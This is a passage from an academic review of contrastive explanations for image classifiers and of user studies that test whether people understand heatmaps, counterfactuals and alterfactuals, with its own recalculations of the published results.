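Readers must know the alternative class to draw any of the conclusions in the table. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that readers who aren't given an alternative will supply their own. They studied text classifiers whose explanations highlight words, but intend the argument to apply to explanations in general.

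According to Miller's review, people seek explanations relative to an alternative, often an unspoken one. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation of why he drank water rather than nothing, but a bad explanation of why he drank water rather than tea, which would also have quenched his thirst. "Because he hates tea" answers only the question about tea. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people understand every explanation against some alternative, even when the method that produced it doesn't mention one. If the reader's alternative differs from the method's, the reader will misunderstand even a faithful explanation.

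Jacovi and Goldberg also show more generally how a faithful explanation can mislead. In some text classifiers, one program selects words and a second predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation, because the second program has no other input. But the first program could signal the label through the positions of the words it selects, whatever the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the prediction from the positions alone. On film reviews, where random guessing is right half the time, it was right 59.7% of the time for one system and 62.8% for another. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the second program used the positions, but readers can't be sure that it used only the meaning of the words.

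Jacovi and Goldberg list claims that readers might make about highlighted text, including that it supports the decision and that it contains all the information behind it. The spike and the strings are counterexamples to the corresponding claims about a heatmap. But Jacovi and Goldberg came up with the list themselves, without asking readers what they believed.

Suppose readers see a heatmap that explains why a classifier predicted "cello" rather than "violin", but they are told only the prediction and not the alternative. The table shows which of their conclusions would be true.

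| Alternative in the reader's mind | "The strings made no difference" | "The spike counted for cello" | "The lower body counted for cello" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | true | true | true |
| Banjo | false (+2) | false (0) | true (+2) |
| No cello in the picture | false (3 of the 6 points) | false (0) | true (2 of the 6 points) |

The table supports the conditional part of the argument, since the same map is right or wrong depending on the alternative. It doesn't show that readers always have an alternative in mind. Someone who takes the map as a picture of what the classifier used, without comparing it to anything, would make the same mistakes as the reader in the last row. Van Bouwel and Weber's plain-fact questions, which have no implicit contrast, suggest that such readers exist. To tell these two kinds of reader apart, an experimenter could show everyone the same map but vary the context,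 for instance by showing some people banjos beforehand. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, people's conclusions should vary with the context.

An experimenter's question can also supply the alternative. In the user study for *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 recruits from 21 countries each saw 31 heatmaps without the text prompts used to produce them. They had to say which of two objects in the photograph the model was focusing on, and how confident they were, so they knew what to compare. This task is easier than the cello case because two objects are usually in different places, whereas "cello" and "violin" are rival labels for one object.

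### Comparing the map with one's own

*See What I Mean?* (2025) describes how someone might read a heatmap of a tench, a freshwater fish. The reader first notices the most prominent red region, interprets it using what they know about heatmaps, and then adds what they know about the classifier, the data and the explanation method. This example illustrates a theory and is not a finding, but it suggests that readers will recognise a map as contrastive only if they already know about the method or the map is labelled as contrastive.

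Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, make the interpretation step precise enough to calculate. They propose that people expect a classifier to label images as they would themselves. When people see a heatmap, they compare it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and they shift their belief towards the label whose drawing matches best. With two possible labels, the belief that the classifier chose class c is

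belief(c) = prior(c) × fit(c) / (sum of prior × fit over both labels)

fit(c) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity(c)))

similarity(c) = (sum of map × drawing over all pixels) / (length of the map × length of the drawing)

The prior is the belief before seeing a map. The similarity is 1 when the map and the drawing for c have the same pattern, and 0 when they don't overlap. The length of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The number λ sets how quickly the fit falls as the similarity falls, and is the only one Yang and colleagues adjusted to match people's answers.

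Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given. One was the true label, and the other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if it had been right, a class that it often confused with the true one. After exclusions, there were 41 participants who saw only the photographs and 46 who also saw heatmaps. To make each map, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the predicted class with a high probability. The maps did not specify an alternative class, but participants could get one from the two labels on the screen.

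Other participants drew the maps that people would expect. One group marked regions for the true labels and another marked regions for the rival labels. Yang and colleagues averaged the drawings for each label. They excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the rest, which removed 95 of the 160 people in the true-label group and 8 of the 80 in the rival-label group.

Without heatmaps, participants expected the true label 73% of the time, which fits the idea that people project their own judgment onto the classifier. The next table shows how often they correctly predicted the classifier's label, calculated from the published regression.

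| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |
| Classifier right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |

The maps helped people spot the classifier's mistakes, but even with a map, people predicted those mistakes slightly less often than they would have by tossing a coin. On average, a map raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, but it lowered it for 33 of the 89 photographs.

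The theory's predictions of accuracy for each photograph correlated closely with people's actual accuracy (ρ = .86). Some of that correlation is to be expected, because the theory takes its priors from the answers of the group without maps, and those answers are already a good guide to which photographs are hard. A better test is to measure the theory against its priors alone. Adding the comparison with the drawings reduced the mean squared error by 0.014 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024). Measuring similarity by plain differences between pixels gave slightly worse predictions, as did a version in which a closer match didn't always mean a better fit.

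A weakness of the drawing task is that people who drew for the true label only had to enclose the object, while those who drew for the rival label had to mark the regions they believed "the robot attended to". For true labels, the experiment therefore compared heatmaps with outlines of objects. Its results could also mean simply that people expect the map to cover the object the label names and become suspicious when it doesn't.

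### What people infer from a cited cause

People also draw conclusions from someone's choice to mention a cause. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) begins with the example of Suzy, who needs to pass two tests to enter medical school and is weak in one of the subjects. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most listeners would guess that anatomy was her weak subject, although she didn't say so.

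The researchers tested such inferences with animations. Two balls, A and B, each had to pass a barrier to reach a third ball. One barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In one version, both balls had to hit the third to send it through a gate, while in the other, one hit was enough. In every test scene, both balls got through. Some participants saw a similar story instead, in which two employees set off a motion detector and one of them had orders to stay away.

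The first experiment had 154 participants. Those who had to choose an explanation cited the unusual cause 89% of the time when both causes were necessary, but only 32% when either was enough. They then learned which cause a man called Ben had cited, and judged whether it was the unusual one. Their average answer was 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either was enough, on a scale where 100 meant certainly unusual.

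The second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the task. Participants knew whether Ben's cause was unusual and had to infer whether both causes had been necessary. On a scale where 100 meant they were certain both were necessary, they averaged 74 if he had cited the unusual cause and 27 if he had cited the usual one. The paper compares these answers with what Bayes' rule predicts from the rates at which participants chose each explanation. For the unusual cause, the rule gives 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 73%, close to the average answer. For the usual cause, the paper reports 27.5%, but the correct calculation is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 16%. So people's inferences went in the right direction, but for the usual cause they were weaker than their own choices implied.

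People made the strongest inferences when the explanations they chose themselves differed most between the two kinds of scene. Kirfel and colleagues conclude that listeners ask what they would have said in each possible situation, which is close to Yang and colleagues' account of heatmaps. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard later developed a formal theory of explanation as communication along these lines in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025).

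This strategy works with people because speakers and listeners tend to choose causes in the same way. A heatmap program, however, colours each region by its contribution, however ordinary the region is. If a reader knows that the spike is rarely visible in photographs of cellos, sees it marked on the map and treats the map like Ben's answer, they will infer that the classifier needed the spike as well as the lower body. But the classifier still predicts "cello" without the spike, by a margin of 1. Nobody in these experiments saw a heatmap, and each explanation cited a single cause. The inference from a map may be weaker, because a heatmap usually marks several regions and, as *Plural Causes* notes, people also sometimes select more than one cause.

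### Reading a contrastive map as a pointwise one

Yang and colleagues didn't test contrastive maps, but their formula predicts what would happen if readers mistook one for a pointwise map. Suppose readers would mark the whole instrument for "cello". For "violin", one reader would mark the strings and neck, and another would mark the lower body, where a violin has its chin rest. The table gives each reader's belief that the classifier chose "cello" rather than "violin". The calculation starts from the 73% in the experiment, sets λ to 4 (an invented value), treats the four regions as equal in size and leaves out negative values.

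| Reader's drawing for "violin" | No map | Pointwise map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings and neck | 73% | 76% | 98% |
| Lower body | 73% | 89% | 61% |

The contrastive map doesn't overlap at all with the first reader's drawing for "violin", so this reader is almost certain of the correct label. But they may still wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores strings. Researchers who asked only for the label would count the answer as a success and miss the false belief.

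For the second reader, the contrastive map has a similarity of 0.69 to the drawing for "cello" and 0.83 to the drawing for "violin". The map therefore lowers this reader's belief in "cello", although everything it marks favours "cello" over "violin". The reader sees a bright lower body and takes it as the place where the classifier found a violin. The pointwise map wouldn't cause this mistake, because it also marks the strings and the neck.

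Naming the alternative should help, because readers can then compare the map with what they would mark for "cello rather than violin". If they would mark the lower body and the spike, the similarity between the map and their marks rises to 0.98. The second reader might still mark the lower body for "violin rather than cello", and would then be 83% confident that the classifier chose "cello". That is higher than 61%, but still lower than with the pointwise map. This reader expects the two instruments to differ in the lower body, so a bright lower body would make sense to them whichever label the classifier had chosen.

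## Experiments on whether people understand the classifier

Yang and colleagues' formula predicts that a reader will mistake the cello's bright lower body for a sign of a violin, but this is only a prediction. To find out how people respond, researchers have shown contrastive explanations to students and to paid volunteers online. The questions they ask limit what they can conclude. Some researchers ask how convincing or useful an explanation is, others ask people to predict the classifier's output (a test called forward simulation), and a few ask which features the classifier relies on.

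### Ratings of confidence and usefulness

Wang and colleagues tested their counterfactual-based maps on 100 engineering students aged 18 to 30. Each student answered ten sets of questions about ImageNet photographs. They first guessed which classes the classifier might choose. They then saw its actual result with three heatmaps, one from the new method and two from the pointwise methods Grad-CAM and I-GOS, and rated how much each map convinced them of the result.

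| Heatmap | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual-based map | 4.34 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.02 | 0.49 |
| I-GOS | 2.93 | 0.84 |

The new maps scored 0.32 points higher than Grad-CAM. If the standard deviations describe the spread across the 100 students, a rough 95% interval for this difference is 0.16 to 0.49. At the end, 92% of the students said the contrastive explanation had improved their confidence.

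The students guessed before they saw any heatmap, and the paper gives no scores for those guesses, so the results don't show whether the maps helped anyone to predict or understand the classifier. It is also unclear what the confidence scale measured, because Wang and colleagues describe it as confidence in one's answer or understanding but report the results as confidence in the model. More confidence in the model is desirable only when the model is right. If a classifier labels a double bass "cello", a good explanation should leave people less convinced, but the published averages don't separate correct predictions from mistakes. People can also find a map convincing without knowing how to read it, since even its inventors were inconsistent about what its two colours mean.

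Luss and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to recruit 200 people who worked in information technology. In each of 24 trials, participants saw a celebrity's face, the classifier's label for it (such as a young male who is smiling), and an explanation. They chose one of five answers, ranging from not understanding the explanation to understanding completely which features the classifier had used. They then saw a second explanation, made by a different method, and judged how much it added.

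The first 100 participants compared CEM-MAF, the method that adds attributes such as makeup, with Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the most influential patches. Luss and colleagues describe CEM-MAF's advantage in usefulness as clear but slight. The other 100 participants rated CEM-MAF's pertinent negative and pertinent positive separately. The advantage came mostly from the pertinent negative, and the pertinent positive did about as well as Grad-CAM.

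The pertinent negative came with text naming the change, while the other explanations were pictures that participants had to interpret. Luss and colleagues think this is why participants preferred it, and they suggest adding text to the other methods too. Until someone does that, we can't tell from the ratings whether participants valued the contrast or the text. CEM-MAF also had an advantage in the first survey because it gave participants two pieces of information, while each of the other methods gave one.

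Participants judged their own understanding, so a wrong caption could get a high rating. Captions in the paper mention high cheekbones and oval faces. On 1,000 test photographs, the program that detects high cheekbones was right 84.5% of the time, and the one that detects oval faces only 63.7%.

Participants may also have given low ratings to some of the more informative explanations. They found pictures with few highlighted patches less useful. But a very small pertinent positive can be accurate, and it means the classifier needs very little of the face to produce its label. Luss and colleagues regard this as a warning sign and suggest using it to find classifiers that need further checking before anyone relies on them.

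*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) tested explanations that name the concepts to add or remove. *CX-ToM* (2021), a later paper on the same kind of explanation, gives the example of a goat that the classifier would label a sheep if it had wool and no beard or horns. According to Delaney and colleagues' summary of the CoCoX experiment, CoCoX came first on both measures, and CEM and the patch-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues were next best. All three methods are contrastive, so the ranking compares ways of presenting a contrast and doesn't show whether a contrast helps. CEM is also a weak baseline for colour photographs, since its developers later accepted that it doesn't work on them.

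*CX-ToM* points out that one image can have several sets of such changes, and that the method picks one of them. People who know this will expect that other changes could also switch the classification from goat to sheep, but people who take the list as complete may be just as satisfied with the explanation.

Trust in a classifier is also a poor measure of understanding. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Learning about the bias had not made them trust the model less.

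### Matching heatmaps to labels

Xie and colleagues showed participants a photograph, two labels that the classifier often confuses, such as "cello" and "violin", and a heatmap for each label. Participants had to match each heatmap to its label.

One group was 60 postgraduates on a machine learning course who had trained image classifiers but hadn't yet studied explanation methods. The other was 60 first-year undergraduates who had never trained one. Xie and colleagues randomly split each group into three sets of about 20 people. One set saw ordinary pointwise maps, another saw maps made with SCOUT's multiplication rule, and the third saw the two-stage contrastive maps. All the maps came from RISE, a technique that covers random parts of the photograph and records how the classifier's scores change.

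Participants first practised on example photographs, guessing how the labels and maps matched and then seeing the correct answer on the next page. They then did the same task on new photographs without being told the answers. Each person completed two rounds, with a different pair of classes in each. The table gives the results with their 95% intervals. Confidence is on a scale from 1 ("not sure") to 5 ("completely sure").

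| Group and maps | Correct matches | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates, ordinary | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
| Postgraduates, SCOUT's rule | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 2.6 ± 0.2 |
| Postgraduates, two-stage | 0.83 ± 0.09 | 3.6 ± 0.2 |
| First-years, ordinary | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 1.4 ± 0.1 |
| First-years, SCOUT's rule | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 2.8 ± 0.2 |
| First-years, two-stage | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |

People could match the two labels to the two maps in only two ways, so random guessing would be right half the time. Both groups did far better than chance with the two-stage maps. With SCOUT's rule, neither group was clearly better than chance. With ordinary maps, both groups did slightly worse than chance, and the intervals exclude 0.5. Xie and colleagues don't discuss the below-chance results. Some feature of the ordinary maps may have led people to the wrong answer, or the intervals may be too narrow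 for groups this small.

The first-years' results show that confidence can grow without understanding, so measuring only confidence would have made SCOUT's maps look successful. Their confidence was twice as high with SCOUT's rule as with ordinary maps, a difference of 1.4 ± 0.2 points. Their accuracy was higher by 0.11 ± 0.13, which is compatible with no improvement, and was still no better than chance.

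Xie and colleagues also conclude that people with experience learn more from the two-stage maps. The postgraduates' lead was 0.08 ± 0.15, which is too uncertain to support that conclusion.

The task suits contrastive maps well. When a group contains two classes, the subtraction leaves each pixel bright on at most one of the two maps. Ordinary maps for cello and violin may both cover the strings, and people then can't tell the maps apart however long they study them. The result shows that the two-stage maps separate the classes in a way people can learn, as Xie and colleagues intended, but not that people with these maps know more about the classifier in general. Someone who learned from the ordinary maps that the strings count towards both labels wouldn't score any higher for knowing it.

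It is also uncertain which part of the method helped. Unlike SCOUT, the two-stage method contrasts groups before classes, and it subtracts maps where SCOUT multiplies them. Testing a version that subtracts maps in a single stage would have separated the two effects. Xie and colleagues left it out, partly because it produces the same maps as the two-stage method when all the top classes belong to one group.

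The pairs of classes may have made the task easier than usual. According to their supplement, Xie and colleagues removed unfamiliar and ambiguous classes, and ten AI researchers then voted for the pairs they found most interesting. The chosen pairs include ambulance and police van, and basketball and volleyball. In one photograph, the two-stage map for "ambulance" highlights a red cross, which people could match to an ambulance without any training, whereas a beginner would have no such clue for telling apart two similar species of albatross.

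### Guessing the label from an altered image

In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) compared counterfactuals, which change an image as little as possible to get a different label, with what they call alterfactuals. An alterfactual changes the image as much as possible while keeping both its label and its distance to the boundary between the classes. It is meant to show people what the classifier ignores. For example, an alterfactual of a boot might change its colour and the width of its shaft.

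"Irrelevant" here means only that changing a feature leaves the margin between the two classes unchanged. Removing the strings from the cello leaves its margin over "violin" at 2, so an alterfactual for these two classes could remove them, even though they supply half of the cello logit. Relevant changes can also cancel each other out. Removing the neck raises the margin by 0.5 and removing half of the spike lowers it by 0.5, so a picture with both changes is as far from the boundary as the original. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance doesn't guarantee that only irrelevant features have changed.

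Their classifier distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers in small greyscale pictures with 96.7% accuracy. They recruited 131 people aged 18 to 29 at a university and randomly assigned 32 or 33 to each of four conditions: no explanation, counterfactuals, alterfactuals, or both. For each of eight pictures, participants predicted the classifier's label and then learned what it was.

The classifier had mislabelled four of the eight pictures. Including so many errors was sensible, because a person who simply named the shoe in each picture would score only four out of eight. On randomly chosen pictures, the same person would be right about 97% of the time without knowing anything about the classifier.

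The table compares the groups' accuracy. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Comparison | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals over no explanation | 0.28 | .258 |
| Alterfactuals over no explanation | 0.79 | .002 |
| Both over no explanation | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Alterfactuals over counterfactuals | 0.51 | .042 |
| Both over counterfactuals | 0.69 | .006 |
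| Both over alterfactuals | 0.18 | .478 |

Counterfactuals alone didn't help significantly. But with groups of this size, a 95% interval for their effect runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable benefit. The advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals is also uncertain, because with six comparisons a difference is more likely to appear by chance. A common correction for this would require a p below about .008. By that standard, alterfactuals alone no longer do significantly better than counterfactuals, although the combination still does.

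Participants could see the explanations while making their predictions, which may account for much of the result. Suppose the classifier has labelled a sneaker "ankle boot". The alterfactual must keep that label while changing everything else as much as possible, and its generator is also trained to make pictures that resemble others with the same label. The altered picture may therefore look like an ordinary boot, in which case a participant can predict the label correctly just by naming the object in it, without knowing why the classifier mislabelled the sneaker.

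A counterfactual also reveals the answer, but indirectly. It shows the picture changed until the classifier labels it "sneaker", so the participant has to recognise a sneaker and then answer "ankle boot". This extra step could explain why people did worse with counterfactuals, even if they learned just as much about the classifier from them. To find out, the researchers could have shown some participants only the altered picture and the rule for using it. If those participants did as well as the ones who also saw the original picture, comparing the two pictures did not improve the score.

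Mertes and colleagues had also checked that every altered picture they showed participants received the intended label. Across their test pictures, 12.3% of the counterfactuals and 3.8% of the alterfactuals did not receive the intended label, so outside the experiment, people who relied on the rule would sometimes get the wrong answer.

Counterfactuals had done better in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, who tested GANterfactual, their method for altering chest X-rays, on people without medical training. Mertes and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that counterfactuals can have significant advantages over methods that highlight important features, both in how well people understand a classifier and in how satisfied they are. The two results are compatible because the experiments used different comparison conditions. An explanation could do better than highlighted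 regions and still be little better than none, as the below-chance scores with ordinary heatmaps suggest.

The alterfactual study found that alterfactuals helped participants predict the classifier's decisions, but it found no significant difference in how satisfied participants were with the explanations (p = .713). The average ratings were 3.54 for counterfactuals, 3.65 for alterfactuals and 3.58 for both together. One of the seven statements participants rated was that the explanations helped them predict the classifier's decision. Asking people how useful an explanation is can therefore miss a real benefit as well as suggest a false one.

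### Finding what the classifier relies on

After the predictions, Mertes and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that each of four features influenced the classifier. The researchers considered two features relevant (the presence of a shaft and of a raised heel) and two irrelevant (the width of the shaft, and the shoe's colour and pattern). The four groups didn't differ significantly on this task (p = .455), and people who had predicted the labels more accurately were no better at identifying what the labels depended on.

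Even the group without explanations did very well on the relevant features, probably because people already know that boots have shafts, so there was little room for improvement. The correct answers were also uncertain, because Mertes and colleagues had chosen the features from their experience with the classifier and from two pointwise explanation methods. An earlier study by several of the same researchers used a made-up classifier with known rules and numerical inputs. In that study, alterfactuals improved people's knowledge of the relevant features but had no substantial effect on their predictions, the opposite of the later result.

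Sixt and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing two animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. The researchers could also vary the colour, the shape of the blocks, the background and the posture. They made some features correlate with the animal's type. When the leg position was ambiguous, for example, a red animal was more likely to be a Stretchy. Because the animals were new to everyone, nobody could know beforehand that colour mattered.

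The researchers then measured what the trained classifier relied on by changing one feature at a time. The last column gives the fraction of the change in the logit that a straight-line relationship with the feature explains.

| Feature | Changes that flipped the label | Typical change in the logit | Explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
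| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Sideways rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Even when researchers fully control the images, they need to define "relevant". Bending the animal flips the label almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks, and it moves the logit slightly more. But rounder blocks tend to move the logit in one direction, while bending moves it in no consistent direction. A participant who called bending relevant would therefore be right about its effect on individual pictures but wrong about the classifier's general tendency.

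The main experiment had 240 participants, who rated each feature as relevant or irrelevant. Each person saw one of three types of explanation, always with 50 images. The baseline was a grid of example images in five columns, ordered by the classifier's output from very certain Peekies to very certain Stretchies. Sixt and colleagues included it because people often find a program's biases by looking at what it does. Twitter's users, for example, discovered that its image-cropping program favoured white people over people of colour. Sixt and colleagues also cite evidence that participants in earlier experiments often relied on a model's predictions rather than the explanations.

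A second group saw counterfactuals, and these were unusually exact. The classifier is an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of features and can turn any such list back into an image. With z for the features and w for the weights that produce the logit, the method computes

new features = z + a × w

change in the logit = a × (length of w squared)

If the squared length of w is 2, setting a to −3 changes the logit from 3 to −3. The network then runs backwards to produce the corresponding image, without a separate generator that could add irrelevant details. Each row of the display shows one animal changing gradually from one class to the other.

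The third group saw concepts extracted from the network, each illustrated by pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

Participants did better with the grid of examples than with the concepts, and about as well overall with the counterfactuals as with the grid, but the counterfactuals helped them judge some features more accurately. The grid, which served as the baseline, left room for improvement, since 50 people in a preliminary study had struggled to find both biases with it. Participants' written comments revealed usability problems with all three displays.

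The poor result for concepts applies mainly to the version that Sixt and colleagues tested. They chose the five concepts that correlated most strongly with the logit, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so no single concept accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in the logit. The display also didn't show which animal a concept favoured. Contrastive concept importance, which scores each concept by its effect on the margin, would show this, but the experiment didn't include it.

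The experiment also did not include heatmaps. The animals would be a hard test for heatmaps because their colour and block shape occupy exactly the same pixels, as do the thickness and spacing of the cello's strings.

The grid of sorted pictures is a demanding comparison because it is easy to make and doesn't explain any single prediction. Xie and colleagues compared their maps with other maps. Mertes and colleagues' control group saw the pictures without explanations and learned the classifier's label after each prediction, but never saw a large set of examples sorted by score. A contrastive method that beats both kinds of control might still teach people less about the classifier than a grid of 50 pictures.

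### What a correct guess leaves open

Predicting a neural network's output is hard even with an explanation. Sixt and colleagues note that participants' accuracy was low in a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which used pointwise heatmaps. People using Yang and colleagues' maps still missed more than half of the classifier's mistakes. The 83% that postgraduates scored with two-stage maps seems high by comparison, but people can score that well and still misread the maps.

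Xie and colleagues told participants that the bright regions of a heatmap are the ones important to the model's prediction, which is the pointwise reading, and used a goldfish as the example. They also said that the study was about how the model distinguishes easily confused classes, so participants could have read the maps pointwise or contrastively. The table compares how a reader of each kind would interpret the map for "cello" rather than "violin", which marks the lower body and the spike. The last column gives the correct answer.

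| Question | Reader who sees a comparison with "violin" | Reader who sees everything that counts towards "cello" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which label does the map belong to? | cello | cello | cello |
| Does covering the lower body reduce the lead over "violin"? | yes | yes | yes, from 2 to 0.5 |
| Does covering the strings lower the cello logit? | the map doesn't show this | no | yes, from 6 to 3 |
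| Does covering the spike lower the cello logit? | the map doesn't show this | yes | no, it stays at 6 |

The matching task includes only the first question, which both readers answer correctly. The second reader's mistake shows up in the answers to the last two questions. An experiment that includes those questions also needs to offer "the map doesn't show this" as an answer. Otherwise the first reader would have to guess, and some of those guesses would look like misunderstandings.

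People could even get a perfect score without learning anything about the classifier. Suppose a program drew a dot in the top left corner for "cello" and in the bottom right corner for "violin". After a few practice rounds with feedback, everyone would match the dots to the labels correctly, although the dots don't show which parts of the photograph mattered. Similarly, people can infer the label from the boot that an alterfactual shows in place of a mislabelled sneaker without learning what produced that label.

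A wrong guess doesn't prove that a participant has misread the explanation. If a classifier distinguishes cellos from violins by the stage floor, a faithful map will highlight the floor. A participant may correctly conclude that the floor favours one label over the other but not know which, because nothing about a floor suggests a cello. They would score poorly because the classifier relies on a cue they wouldn't expect.

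Experiments could reduce these problems by removing the explanations before the test. Participants would study pictures with explanations, then predict the labels of new pictures without them, so no altered image or dot could give away the answer. Their scores would reflect what they had learned about the classifier, or at least about its usual labels. Xie and colleagues kept the explanations on screen throughout their test, as did Mertes and colleagues.

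To learn how people read the maps, researchers would have to ask them about the maps directly. Wang and colleagues showed the same students contrastive and pointwise maps, but asked only how convincing they were. Xie and colleagues set a task with correct answers, but gave each person only one kind of map. A better experiment could show every participant both kinds, in random order, with questions like those in the table. With invented objects such as Peeky and Stretchy, the researchers would know the correct answers and participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The experiment would need at least three such objects, because with only two classes every question about one is also a question about the other.

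An experiment could show half of the participants the name of the alternative class beside each contrastive map, and show the other half only the map. If the label makes people less likely to make the mistake of saying that an unmarked region has no effect on the predicted class's logit, that would be evidence that it changes how they read the map. If it only makes them more confident, they are probably still making that mistake.

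## Experiments on learning the classes and on deciding with AI

Many people who look at an explanation don't need to know how the classifier works. A birdwatcher may want to learn to tell two warblers apart without help, and a radiologist may have to decide whether to accept the classifier's finding on an X-ray. An explanation can suit one purpose and not another. A faithful heatmap that marks the sea behind an albatross gives a user a reason to doubt the label, but it doesn't help a birdwatcher recognize an albatross. A birdwatcher can learn the difference between two species from a drawing in a field guide, though the drawing doesn't explain any classifier.

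### Teaching people to tell birds apart

In machine teaching, researchers train people with explanations and then test them without any. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) highlighted the parts of each picture that were responsible for its class. On average, their learners did better on difficult test images than people taught with existing methods, which typically gave feedback only on the label.

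Those highlights were pointwise. When two classes are similar, a contrastive explanation ought to teach more, because it leaves out what they share.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their patch-swapping method helps people learn to tell bird species apart. In the training phase, people saw a photograph of a bird and chose between two species, called Alpha and Bravo, with an example picture of each in view. In some sessions, people who chose wrongly learned only that they were wrong. In others, they also saw either a Grad-CAM map or the regions that the method would swap between this bird and a bird of the other species. The test phase had no example pictures and no feedback. Each session covered one pair of species, with nine training pictures and five test pictures, and took just under four minutes. The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who did about six sessions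 each.

Wang and Vasconcelos made the task harder by choosing the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which both vary a lot in appearance and can't be told apart by colour alone. Learners first saw 20 pictures, and all of them chose "Don't know" every time. They then studied ten pairs of birds with the regions chosen by SCOUT lit up and the rest darkened, and finally classified 20 birds. For comparison, other learners studied the same kind of pairs with randomly chosen regions lit up, or with nothing darkened.

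Vandenhende and colleagues used a similar design on 155 pairs of species that their classifier often confused. They hid the names, since a name like "red-headed woodpecker" reveals the answer. They recruited 25 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants studied ten pairs of pictures for each pair of species, with everything outside the explained region blurred, and then classified ten test images. The table gives test accuracy in all three experiments, where guessing would score 50%.

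| Experiment | What learners saw in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Whether the answer was wrong | 71.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | Also a Grad-CAM map | 74.3% |
| Goyal and colleagues | Also the swapped regions | 78.8% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | Pairs with random regions lit | 60% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | Pairs with nothing darkened | 77% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | Pairs with SCOUT's regions lit | 95% |
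| Vandenhende and colleagues | Regions from Goyal and colleagues' method | 76.7% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | SCOUT's regions | 77.4% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | Regions from their own method | 80.5% |

### The explanation or the pair of pictures

A learner who sees two species side by side can find differences without any explanation. The best measure of this is the 77% for pairs with nothing darkened, which is 27 points above guessing. SCOUT's regions added another 18 points. The 60% for random regions suggests that lighting up part of a picture doesn't help unless it is the right part. None of these learners saw pointwise highlights, though, so any method that marked the places where the two warblers differ might have done as well as SCOUT.

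Goyal and colleagues compared contrastive and pointwise explanations, but the result is weak. They report 87% confidence that their contrastive explanations work better than no explanation, and only 51% confidence that they work better than Grad-CAM, a pointwise method. Researchers usually require 95%. They conclude that the comparison with Grad-CAM needs further study. In a smaller experiment, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with the swapped regions and 61.7% without an explanation.

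During training, all the learners in that experiment could see an example of each species and compare the two. But the swapped regions came from a picture of the other species in a similar pose, and a well-matched pair is easier to compare regardless of what the boxes mark. Learners saw an explanation only after a mistake, so someone who guessed throughout would have seen four or five in a session, while someone who learned quickly might have seen one.

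The 95% for SCOUT comes from one pair of species. The same method scored 77.4% across the 155 pairs that Vandenhende and colleagues used. The people and displays also differed, but the lower figure is a better guide to what learners can expect because it covers more pairs. Their experiment had no group that saw the pictures without blurring, so it does not show whether any of the three methods beat plain side-by-side comparison. Blurring ensures that people learn only from the explained region, but it also hides other regions they could have learned from.

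The winning method's lead over SCOUT is also small, at 3.1 points. If every participant did each of the 155 tasks once per method, there were 1,550 answers per method, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.0 points for the lead. The true interval is wider because the same people answered many of the questions.

Vandenhende and colleagues ran a second comparison to test whether the two marked regions need to show the same part of the bird. They picked image pairs for which their own method matched the parts better than the other two methods did. Learners scored 82.1% with their method, 64.3% with Goyal and colleagues' method and 62.8% with SCOUT. The gap was wider than in the first comparison almost entirely because scores with the other two methods fell by 12 to 15 points, while scores with theirs rose by less than two. This supports the idea that pairing a wing with a head confuses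 learners, but it isn't a fair ranking of the methods, because the choice of image pairs favoured theirs.

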